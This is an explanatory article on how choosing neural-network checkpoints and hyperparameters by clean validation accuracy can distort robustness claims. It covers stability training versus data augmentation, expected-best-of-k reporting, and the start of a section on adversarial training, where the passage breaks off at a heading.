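# Model selection on clean validation data and the bias it introduces into robustness claims for neural networks

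## How a network is selected and what a robustness claim says

In model selection, a developer picks one trained model from several candidates. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the output fits a collection of labelled examples. Developers usually train many versions of a network, compare their accuracy on examples kept out of training, and keep the most accurate version. These held-out examples tend to resemble the training data, with the same kind of photograph from the same cameras and hospitals.

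A robustness claim is a statement that a model or training method keeps its accuracy on distorted or attacked inputs, or on inputs that differ from the training data in some other way. Examples include noisy photographs and tissue scans from a hospital that supplied no training images. Researchers often make such claims about networks that they first picked for accuracy on ordinary data. If the candidate networks differ in robustness, this choice affects the result of the robustness test, and in some comparisons it determines which of two methods scores higher.

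### Data sets and candidates

A developer usually divides the labelled examples into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate networks, and the test set to measure the final accuracy of the selected network. All three sets normally come from the same source, so they follow the same distribution (how often each kind of input and label occurs).

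*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes model selection as the choice of hyperparameters, training checkpoints and architecture variants. A checkpoint is the saved state of a network at one point in training. A developer who saves the network after each of 30 epochs (passes through the training set) has 30 candidate networks from one run. A hyperparameter setting is one combination of choices that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the strength of the noise added to the training images.

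Another choice is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, included the seed among the choices they tuned. Across their five benchmarks, it accounted for 16 to 28% of the total importance of those choices, compared with 24 to 32% for the learning rate, which mattered most.

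Choosing among checkpoints is called early stopping. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a classic guide for practitioners, describes a simple version. The developer holds back part of the training data, say one example in three, as a validation set, trains on the rest, and checks the validation error every few epochs. Once the error is higher than at the previous check, the developer stops and goes back to the weights from that previous check. Real error curves are bumpier than this procedure assumes. One of Prechelt's has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and the lowest point is at epoch 205. A network overfits when it fits accidents of its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Practical versions therefore train for longer and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score from anywhere in the run. As Prechelt states, the method assumes that the error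 on the validation set will be similar to the error in real use.

A robustness claim is about cases where that assumption may fail. Clean data are undistorted data from the same distribution as the training data ("in-distribution" or "ID" in many papers), and clean accuracy is accuracy on them. A distortion changes an input but leaves its correct label unchanged. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after heavy compression. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) covers a typical list: random noise, JPEG compression, shrinking an image and enlarging it again, rotation, off-centre cropping, and adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly in a direction that increases the network's error. Shifted data are data from any distribution other than the training one ("out-of-distribution"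 or "OOD" in many papers), such as distorted images or scans from a new hospital.

### Clean selection and selection loss

A selection rule is the procedure that picks one candidate from many: which data, which score, which constraint. The commonest one is clean selection. Write $C$ for the set of candidates and $A_{\text{clean}}(c)$ for the accuracy of candidate $c$ on clean validation data. Clean selection picks

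$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} A_{\text{clean}}(c),$$

that is, the candidate with the highest clean validation accuracy. Shifted accuracy, $A_{\text{shift}}(c)$, appears nowhere in the formula. What its absence costs is the selection loss, the shifted accuracy of the best available candidate minus that of the candidate the rule picked:

$$L = \max_{c \in C} A_{\text{shift}}(c) - A_{\text{shift}}(\hat{c}).$$

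The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the clean winner is also the most robust candidate. Computing it requires labelled shifted data, so researchers can use it to analyse a past experiment, but it does not directly help a developer during one. The loss also depends on the pool. Adding an unusually robust candidate that clean selection passes over raises the loss, even though the selected network does not change.

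Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, measured this quantity on eight image-classification tasks, calling it "measured target regret". Each task had 64 hyperparameter settings and a test on a kind of image absent from training. On average, the candidate selected on clean data scored 0.943 percentage points below the best candidate on that test. This loss is modest compared with the gap between the best and median candidates, which ranged from 2.8 to 9.5 points across tasks. It may also be somewhat overestimated, because noise tends to inflate the highest of 64 measured scores.

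The loss from clean selection can be larger. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that clean selection fell short of oracle selection by 9.26% on average when the test inputs combined familiar attributes in ways missing from the training data. Oracle selection picks the candidate using labelled data from the test distribution. It shows roughly how well the best candidate in the pool could do, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method because it requires access to that distribution. A large loss also does not prove that another practical rule would have done better. In the same experiments, clean validation was usually a better guide than validation on one held-out combination of attributes. In Zaveri's eight tasks, a rule that averaged accuracy over whole held-out domains lost 2.063 points, more than twice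 as much as clean selection.

Selecting on clean data is the default because clean data are available, while the shift a network will encounter is often unknown. Kutlusan and Li (2026) point out in *Medical Image Segmentation* that selection has to use data available at training time, which by construction come from the training distribution. This does little harm when clean and shifted accuracy rise together, as they usually do, but *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites cases in which the two are unrelated or move in opposite directions.

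### Three ways to distort a claim

Selecting a network on clean validation data can distort a robustness claim because it can favor the wrong point on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, it can't distinguish between candidates with equal clean accuracy, and it can affect two compared methods unequally.

Many training choices improve robustness but lower clean accuracy. For example, adding a little noise to the training images may leave clean accuracy unchanged, while adding a lot may lower it by one point and raise accuracy on noisy photographs by many points. A developer who selects on clean accuracy rejects every such trade-off, however large the gain in robustness, because the selection formula includes only clean accuracy. The same can happen within a single run if clean accuracy rises by a few tenths of a point in the late epochs while accuracy on distorted images falls.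 A researcher who then reports that the method gives little robustness has tested it at a setting that nobody who cared about robustness would have chosen.

Choosing among networks with equal clean accuracy involves no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The best candidates in a pool often have similar clean accuracy. A network that classifies 95% of 10,000 validation images correctly has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a lead of 0.1 points may mean nothing. If these networks differ widely in shifted accuracy, the choice among them is arbitrary with respect to robustness, and so is the published robustness figure. Selecting the highest clean score can even favor less robust networks. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) covers 112 hyperparameter settings for a model that reads sensor data. Of these,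 83 scored above 0.95 on the clean test, a random split of the data. Among those 83, the rank correlation between the clean score and the score on shifted data was −0.56 for unfamiliar devices and −0.65 for unfamiliar subjects.

A researcher who applies the same rule to both methods can still treat them unequally, because the selection loss depends on both the rule and the pool, and each method produces a different pool.

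### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Two training methods, A and B, each yield three checkpoints, and a researcher wants to know which method is more robust. To keep the example simple, each checkpoint's accuracies are the same on validation and test images.

| Candidate | Clean accuracy (%) | Distorted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, checkpoint 1 | 90.0 | 70 |
| A, checkpoint 2 | 91.0 | 66 |
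| A, checkpoint 3 | 91.5 | 60 |
| B, checkpoint 1 | 89.5 | 64 |
| B, checkpoint 2 | 90.5 | 65 |
| B, checkpoint 3 | 91.0 | 64 |

Clean selection chooses checkpoint 3 for both methods. Their distorted accuracies are 60 for A and 64 for B, so B looks more robust by 4 points. Selection on distorted data chooses checkpoint 1 for A and checkpoint 2 for B. Their distorted accuracies are then 70 and 65, so A looks more robust by 5 points. The selection loss of the clean rule is 70 − 60 = 10 for A and 65 − 64 = 1 for B.

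A little algebra shows when such a reversal happens. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the shifted accuracies of the selected candidates, $S^*_A$ and $S^*_B$ those of the best available ones, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ the selection losses. By definition $S_A = S^*_A - L_A$, and likewise for B, so

$$S_A - S_B = (S^*_A - S^*_B) - (L_A - L_B).$$

In the example, this is −4 = 5 − 9. The comparison ranks the methods in the wrong order because their losses differ by 9 points, which is more than A's real lead of 5. If both methods had lost 10 points, A's lead would still have been 5 points, but each method's absolute figure would have been far too low as a measure of what the method can do.

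The measurements in the table are correct, including the 60% accuracy of method A's checkpoint 3 on distorted images. But the claim "B is more robust than A" leaves out the rule used to select the checkpoints. For a developer who can only tune on clean data, B is the better choice for distorted images. A developer with a distorted validation set (held-out examples with distortions applied, used to choose a model and not to report its final score) would do better with A, but would give up 1.5 points of A's clean accuracy.

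The same reversal occurs on a smaller scale in real experiments. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on photographs altered by 19 types of corruption. Two of their methods were Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and vicinal risk minimization, which trains on randomly perturbed copies of the images. With clean selection, Mixup had the lower error on corrupted images, 23.0% against 25.0%. With oracle selection, vicinal risk minimization had the lower error, 20.9% against 21.8%. Ordinary training without any robustness technique had an error of 25.1%, so under clean selection vicinal risk minimization appears to give almost no benefit, although a better-chosen setting reduced the error by about 4 points.

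However, the oracle rule picked a setting separately for each of four groups of corruptions, so part of its advantage comes from using several networks where clean selection used one. The best method, a form of training against worst-case changes to the data, had a large enough lead to rank first under both rules, with errors of 19.5% and 14.2%.

Researchers can also make a comparison unfair by tuning their own method on shifted data and the rival method on clean data. In the invented example, their method would then score 70 and the rival 64. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against such comparisons and note that differences in tuning can be mistaken for differences between the methods.

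### Overfitting the validation set is another problem

Machine-learning courses teach a different model-selection bias, which comes from looking at the same held-out data too often. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives machine-learning competitions as the standard example, in which teams submit one model after another and see how each performs on a fixed holdout set. After enough submissions, the top score is partly luck, because some model happened to suit those particular examples.

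Fregonara and colleagues put this into a formula. The accuracy of a candidate with hyperparameters $\lambda$ on a validation set is

$$A(\lambda, \mathcal{D}) + B(\lambda, D_{\text{val}}),$$

where the first term is its accuracy on the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the second is an accident of which examples landed in the sample. Repeated looks exploit the accident. More validation data shrink it, and fresh examples from the same source expose it.

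Neither remedy reduces the bias that clean selection introduces into a robustness claim. If the researcher in the invented example had unlimited clean validation images, the second term would vanish, but clean selection would still choose A's checkpoint 3, because its true clean accuracy is 91.5, the highest of the three. The bias can arise even when the researcher uses the validation set only once, and a fresh clean test set would not reveal it.

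The evidence on the familiar bias is fairly reassuring. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose hyperparameters on the test set. This inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10. The inflation reached 2.8 points on one small language task, but the top-ranked model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, an earlier study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Fregonara and colleagues' results do not extend to robustness claims, because the training, validation and test data in each of their experiments came from one distribution.

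The two biases can occur together. A researcher who tries hundreds of settings against a small distorted validation set is selecting on the right kind of data, but can still choose a setting that suits only those few images.

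## Stability training against data augmentation: clean early stopping and reports of the best and worst settings

In 2019, Laermann and colleagues compared data augmentation and stability training, two ways of making an image classifier robust to distortions. They concluded that stability training performs at least as well as augmentation, and that its results depend much less on the choice of settings.

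Two of their choices could affect this conclusion. Within each training run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest clean validation accuracy, which may favor one method over the other. Across runs, they plotted the best and worst settings, as judged on test images, instead of selecting one. These extremes depend on how many settings a researcher tries.

### The two methods

A classifier with weights $\theta$ gives every class a probability for an image $x$. Its task loss on an image whose correct class is $y$ is

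$$L_0(x, y) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on clean images.

Data augmentation lowers the same loss on distorted copies. If $x'$ is a noisy copy of a photograph of a dog, the network has to learn to label $x'$ as a dog. Laermann and colleagues distorted each training image with probability $p$, so the average loss for one image was

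$$L_{\text{DA}} = p\,L_0(x', y) + (1-p)\,L_0(x, y).$$

With $p = 0.5$, about half of the images in training are clean. With $p = 1$, none are.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) introduced stability training in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*. This method uses the clean image and its distorted copy together:

$$L_{\text{ST}} = L_0(x, y) + \alpha\,D(x, x').$$

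The first term is the task loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, that grows as the network's predictions for the two copies move apart. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it only pushes the network to predict the same thing for $x'$ as for $x$, whether or not that prediction is correct.

For classification, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

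$$D(x, x') = \sum_j P_\theta(j \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(j \mid x)}{P_\theta(j \mid x')}.$$

If a two-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean photograph and 0.6 on the noisy one, the penalty is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be 0 if the two predictions agreed. Swapping the images gives about 0.31, so the measure treats the clean image and the noisy copy differently. That makes sense for noise, where one image is clearly the original. A rotated photograph is as genuine as an upright one, so for rotations and crops Laermann and colleagues added a symmetric version that averages the two directions.

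Zheng and colleagues did not apply the task loss to the distorted copies because augmentation with noise had made their network worse at its original task, ranking images by similarity. They scored the network by subtracting the number of incorrect rankings from the number of correct ones. Augmentation with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount, lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300 at a noise strength of 0.1 and to 5,065 at 0.2. Stability training avoided this damage. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, it left top-guess accuracy on clean images almost unchanged (77.9%, against 77.8% without it) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed images from 61.1% to 67.9%.

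### The experiment

Laermann and colleagues used 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 450 training images and 50 validation images per class, for totals of 90,000 and 10,000. They took their test images from ImageNet's official validation set. The network was ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier.

They first trained a baseline on clean images for 30 epochs, saved it after every epoch, and kept the checkpoint with the best clean validation accuracy. Each later run started from the baseline's weights and lasted 10 epochs, using one method, one training distortion and one setting. From each run they again kept the checkpoint that scored best on clean validation images.

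Each setting combined a distortion strength with a second number, $\alpha$ for stability training or $p$ for augmentation. The researchers tried three values of $\alpha$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10, and two values of $p$, 0.5 and 1. They also labelled one strength of each distortion "practical", based on a subjective guess at what would occur in real use.

| Distortion | Strengths in training | "Practical" strength | Stability settings | Augmentation settings |
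|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0.01, 0.046, 0.22, 1 | 0.05 | 12 | 8 |
| JPEG compression (quality) | 90, 50, 10 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| Thumbnail resizing (pixels) | 20, 110, 200 | 150 | 9 | 6 |
| Adversarial examples (size of change) | seven values, 0.001 to 1 | 0.001 | 21 | 14 |
| Rotation (maximum degrees) | 0, 90, 180 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| Off-centre cropping (maximum pixels) | three values, 0 to 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

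The noise strengths are given for pixel values between 0 and 1. The adversarial examples came from the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

Stability training processes two copies of each image, so over the same number of epochs it uses twice as much raw data as data augmentation. Doubling the epochs for augmentation would equalize the amount of data, but augmentation would then use each label twice as often as stability training. The researchers therefore ran augmentation with Gaussian noise for both 10 and 20 epochs.

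### What clean early stopping does to each method

Clean validation accuracy is a natural measure of progress for stability training, because the first term of the loss is the task loss on clean images. But early stopping on this accuracy doesn't account for the stability penalty, so it might keep a checkpoint from before the penalty had taken full effect. This probably makes little difference, since according to the paper, stability training typically levels off early in a run.

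Early stopping on clean accuracy suits augmentation with $p = 1$ less well. The run starts from a network that the researchers picked for its clean accuracy, and trains for 10 epochs on augmented images only, though some rotations and crops happen to be close to zero and leave the image nearly clean. If clean accuracy drops as the weights adapt to noise while accuracy on noisy images rises, the rule keeps an early checkpoint, perhaps the first, and the comparison understates the robustness that augmentation would have reached by the tenth epoch.

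But clean accuracy might instead drop sharply in the first epoch and recover later. The rule would then keep a late checkpoint, which would do little harm to the comparison. On distortions absent from training, an early checkpoint could even make augmentation look better than it is, because the network is still close to the baseline and has had less time to get worse at anything else.

The experiment does not test this reasoning about the rule. The paper does not report the accuracy of the rejected checkpoints, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or which method gained from it. Testing all 10 checkpoints of each run on distorted images would show both without extra training. The effect could matter, because in adversarial training the choice of checkpoint alone can change a robustness result considerably.

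Under some settings, augmentation badly damaged accuracy on clean images. Clean early stopping cannot have caused this damage and may have reduced it, because any other choice among the same 10 checkpoints would have had equal or lower clean validation accuracy. The damage also implies that the baseline was not among the candidates, since early stopping would otherwise have selected it whenever training made clean accuracy worse.

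### Best and worst at one strength

Laermann and colleagues used the validation set only to pick checkpoints. They reasoned that a developer may not know which distortion a network will meet, so they reported test results for several settings instead of choosing one. One curve shows how the setting that scored highest at the practical strength performed at all test strengths, and another shows the same for the setting that scored lowest there. For stability training, a shaded band also marks the highest and lowest accuracy that any setting reached at each strength.

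The "best" curve therefore comes from clean selection among checkpoints and oracle selection among settings. A developer with only clean data may not find the same setting.

With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, augmentation with $p = 1$ had a higher peak than stability training. It did better at the practical strength of 0.05 but worse at other strengths. One of the four training strengths, 0.046, nearly equals the strength at which the researchers picked the winner. This helped augmentation more, because its gains are largest near the training strength, while those of stability training are spread more evenly. Mixing in clean images with $p = 0.5$ somewhat reduced the harm from bad augmentation settings but lowered accuracy at the practical strength.

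With the worst augmentation settings, the networks lost much of their accuracy even on clean images, an effect the researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, obscures most of the image, and with $p = 1$ the network trains only on such noisy images. Stability training used the same noise strengths but computed its task loss on clean images, and its results varied far less.

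This sensitivity matters less if a developer would notice it. A collapse on clean images lowers clean validation accuracy, so any sensible developer would discard the setting. To that extent, the worst curve exaggerates the practical risk of augmentation.

Damage to accuracy on other distortions is harder to spot. When the researchers trained with thumbnail resizing and tested on JPEG compression, even the best augmentation model scored nearly 10% below the baseline, while stability training did not reduce accuracy. The researchers had already picked the best of the six settings in hindsight, so a poor choice of setting cannot explain the deficit, though a different checkpoint from the same run might have done better. The deficit is surprisingly large, given that the mildest setting left half the images unchanged and only shrank the rest from 224 to 200 pixels before enlarging them again.

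Training for 20 epochs instead of 10 barely improved augmentation's best result on Gaussian noise but substantially improved its worst. Possible reasons are the additional training and the fact that early stopping had 20 checkpoints to choose from. Because the learning rate stayed fixed, a 20-epoch run contains a full 10-epoch run, so its highest clean validation accuracy cannot be lower than it was after 10 epochs. Stability training still had a considerably narrower range of results.

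The attack strength used to select the best model also matters, most clearly for adversarial training, which minimizes an average of the task loss on clean images and on adversarial examples. When Laermann and colleagues selected the best model at a strength of 0.001, adversarial training gave little or no benefit against weak attacks and beat stability training against medium ones. When they selected it at 0.1, adversarial training did worse against weak attacks and better against medium and strong ones, while stability training's results hardly changed. Both sets of results come from the same method and pool of trained networks, but a reader who saw only one set would get a different idea of what adversarial training offers depending on which it was.

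The overall conclusion depends on a similar choice. The researchers state that the best model from stability training outperformed the best from data augmentation in the practical range whenever the training and test distortions matched. For Gaussian noise, this is true for the range as a whole, but augmentation did better at the practical strength itself.

### The expected best of several settings

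The best result in a pool tends to rise as the pool grows, and the worst tends to fall. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on reporting experiments in language processing, gives a simple way to calculate the rise in the best result.

Let $F(v)$ be the probability that one random setting scores at most $v$. The best of $k$ random settings scores at most $v$ only if all $k$ of them do, which has probability $F(v)^k$. Now suppose that a researcher has $n$ results, sorted from lowest to highest as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(n)}$. A share $i/n$ of them scores at most $v_{(i)}$, so the best of $k$ draws is the $i$-th result with probability $(i/n)^k - ((i-1)/n)^k$. The expected best is

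$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

A hypothetical method has four settings that score 50, 58, 62 and 66% on distorted images. Drawing two settings at random with replacement gives 16 equally likely outcomes. The higher score is 66% in seven of them, 62% in five, 58% in three and 50% in one, so the expected best score is 62.25%. The expected worst score is the average of the lower scores over the same 16 outcomes.

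| Number of draws | Expected best (%) | Expected worst (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 53.9 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 52.8 | 11.7 |

The method is the same in every row, but a researcher who tries four settings will on average report a higher best result and a lower worst result than one who tries two.

In the Gaussian noise experiment, stability training had 12 settings and augmentation had 8. If both methods' scores came independently from the same normal distribution, the expected best score would be about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean for 12 draws and 1.42 for 8. With a standard deviation of 5 points, stability training's best score would be about one point higher on average just because it had more attempts. The other distortions have the same imbalance, with 9 settings against 6 or 21 against 14.

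The same arithmetic strengthens other findings. The expected gap between best and worst would be about 3.3 standard deviations for stability training's 12 settings and 2.8 for augmentation's 8. Stability training should therefore have had the wider range if the two methods were equally sensitive to their settings, but its range was much narrower. Augmentation's peak on Gaussian noise is also more impressive than it looks, because the winning curve, with $p = 1$, is the best of only four settings.

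However, these figures are a rough guide, because the researchers chose the settings in each grid rather than drawing them at random. They spaced the settings evenly and placed some at deliberate extremes, and neighbouring settings tend to give similar results. Some settings are duplicates. With a maximum rotation of 0 degrees, the "distorted" copy equals the original, so the stability penalty is 0 for every value of $\alpha$, and three of the nine settings amount to the same plain training. The ranges are also hard to compare, since it is unclear whether $\alpha = 10$ is as extreme for stability training as $p = 1$ is for augmentation.

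A larger pool can raise the expected best score because it may contain a setting that really is better, or one that happens to suit the particular test images. The second effect seems to be minor. Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured it in *Winning by Peeking*, a study of their own automatic model selection program, which had tried many models on the test data and reported the highest score. The inflation grew with the number of models but reached only 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a common formula predicts. All the models were tested on the same examples, so much of the chance variation in their scores was shared and cancelled out when the program compared them.

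Unequal computing time inflated the program's results more than selection on test data did. The program had overrun its time limit, using a median of 120 seconds per data set where the limit was 60. Once Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults, the share of data sets on which it beat its two rivals fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 points of this drop to selection on test data and most of the rest to unequal computing time. The best settings for stability training and augmentation were both picked on the test set, a practice that rarely changed a ranking in the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues. The unequal number of settings is therefore the more serious concern.

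The effect of extra attempts also levels off. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports how much scores are inflated when a researcher trains the same model with many seeds and publishes only the best result. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, going from 5 seeds to 100 roughly doubled the average inflation, from 0.012 to 0.026, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

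### Reporting accuracy against tuning effort

With 8 or 12 settings per method, a researcher can report every result. Readers can then see whether the worst network was a single failure at an unreasonably high noise level or one of many failures, which they cannot learn from the best and worst curves alone. The median is a useful summary because it does not rise steadily as more settings are tried, but it still depends on the range of settings. If a quarter of the settings use overwhelming noise, they will lower the median of any method that such noise harms.

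In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) recommend another summary, the average result of the best quarter of the settings. They trained more than 160,000 programs to control robots or play games from recorded behavior, with up to 200 settings for each pair of algorithm and data set. Rankings based on this average agreed closely with rankings from fresh runs of a good setting with five different seeds. For Gaussian noise, the best quarter would mean three stability settings and two augmentation settings.

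The same study shows why a few settings are a weak basis for comparing methods. Results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairs. In the robot-control tasks, the best score stopped improving much after 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise, which is several times the number tried for either method in the Gaussian noise comparison.

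Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting expected validation performance, a curve that gives the expected best validation score for every number of settings from one up to the number tried. It needs no extra training, because the researcher already has the scores, and it can show that the better model depends on the number of settings tried. In one of their examples, the task was to classify film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had higher expected accuracy with up to 10 settings, and a neural network had higher expected accuracy with more. Reporting only the best of 50 settings would have shown the neural network ahead, by 40.5% to 39.8%.

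At the time, few papers gave readers enough information to work this out. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the range searched. Their checklist includes all three, along with the search method and the criterion for choosing the best settings.

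*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW, two procedures for updating a network's weights, with 23 settings for each. With all 23 available, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons. But a researcher who tried a single random setting would on average fall 13.66% short of the best setting with Muon and 7.52% short with AdamW, measured by validation loss over the whole run. After 10 settings, the shortfalls were 0.67% for Muon and 0.09% for AdamW. Muon was thus better after thorough tuning, but a report of only the best results would not have shown that it was also harder to tune.

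The original formula assumes that the researcher picks the winner by the same score that the curve shows. When a robustness claim uses clean selection, the researcher picks by clean accuracy but reports distorted accuracy. The formula's weights still apply if $i$ ranks the settings by clean accuracy and $v_{(i)}$ is the distorted accuracy of the setting at rank $i$. The curve then shows the distorted accuracy that the researcher can expect after trying $k$ settings and keeping the one with the highest clean accuracy.

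We can illustrate the use of this curve with methods A and B from the invented comparison in the previous section, treating each method's three candidates as settings from which a developer draws at random.

| Settings tried | Expected distorted accuracy, A (%) | Expected distorted accuracy, B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
| 10 | 60.1 | 64.0 |

A has higher distorted accuracy than B only when a developer tries a single setting. Tuning makes A less robust because its candidates with higher clean accuracy have lower distorted accuracy. Ordinary curves of expected validation performance cannot fall in this way, because trying more settings cannot lower the expected best value of the score used for selection.

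Researchers have disagreed about how to estimate the original curve. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula is too low on average whenever $k$ is greater than 1. The reason is that it allows the same result to come up more than once. In the example with four settings, it gives 64.5% for four draws, although a researcher who tries all four will certainly find the 66. They proposed an unbiased alternative that draws without repeats:

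$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here the fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ results in which the $i$-th result is the highest. For two, three and four draws, this version gives 63.3%, 65% and 66%. In a simulation with 25 results per method, the biased formula on average ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order for budgets of 20 to 25 settings.

The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their formula is biased but pointed out that the unbiased one varies more from sample to sample. A third formula varied least but had the largest bias, and they found that the original balanced bias and variance. For a small grid, the choice of formula matters most near the right-hand end of the curve, where $k$ approaches the number of results.

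Having too little data is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) shows this with the same two text classifiers. In one sample of 25 settings, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 settings under one formula and after 20 under the other. In a second sample of 25, it never did so under either formula. Neither curve showed that the data were insufficient.

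Their remedy is a confidence band around the curve. They calculate upper and lower limits for $F(v)$ from the results and raise these limits to the power $k$. They also plot the median of the best score instead of its mean, because half of all searches will do better than the median and half worse. The common alternative to this band is to resample the observed results, but Tang and colleagues found that, for budgets of 20 settings, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

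Valid bands require many more settings than most robustness papers try. In one of their language tasks, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 results for each step of the curve they wanted to bound with 80% confidence. By that standard, the 8 and 12 settings for Gaussian noise would support a comparison for a developer who tries one setting, but hardly for one who tries more. A band that reached 12 draws would need about 75 settings. At 10 epochs each, they would take 750 epochs per method and distortion, or 25 times as much training as the baseline. The settings would also have to be random draws, and the two methods would need comparable search ranges, since any method looks easy to tune when its range contains only good settings.

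*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) reduces the number of training runs needed. It reports results for three networks, including ResNet18 on ImageNet, each trained with 1,024 random settings. Among the better settings, the loss in accuracy grew with the square of the distance from the best setting, plus normally distributed noise from the seed. Fitting this pattern to 48 results gave much tighter bands that extended beyond 48 draws, while the bands without it became useless after 8. However, all of these scores were measured on clean data. The pattern depends on a search that approaches the optimum of the score being modeled, and a search that selects for clean accuracy may remain far from the optimum for distorted accuracy.

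## Adversarial training: the most robust checkpoint comes before the end

Nobody tested the checkpoints that clean early stopping rejected in the comparison of stability training and data augmentation, so the effect of early stopping there is unknown. Better evidence comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked errors on clean and attacked test images throughout training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The most robust checkpoint came well before the end, and on most of their smaller data sets clean accuracy was slightly higher at the end than at that checkpoint.

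### The min-max problem and robust error

For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$, adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on an image. The developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single color value, so under the usual limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$, each value can move by at most 8 of its 256 levels. Some experiments instead limit $\|\delta\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which allows a large change to a few pixels.

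Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random change within the limit. At each step it moves every color value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}), y)\right).$$

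Rice and colleagues mostly used 10 steps of 2/255. A color value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the gradient pushes it upward every time, it reaches 108 within eight steps and stays there. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it usually finds more harmful changes than the single-step attack in the stability training experiments.

Robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies under attack, and robust accuracy is 100% minus that figure. A stronger attack may find image changes that cause errors and that a weaker attack missed. Measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and two measurements are comparable only if they come from the same attack.

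### Robust overfitting

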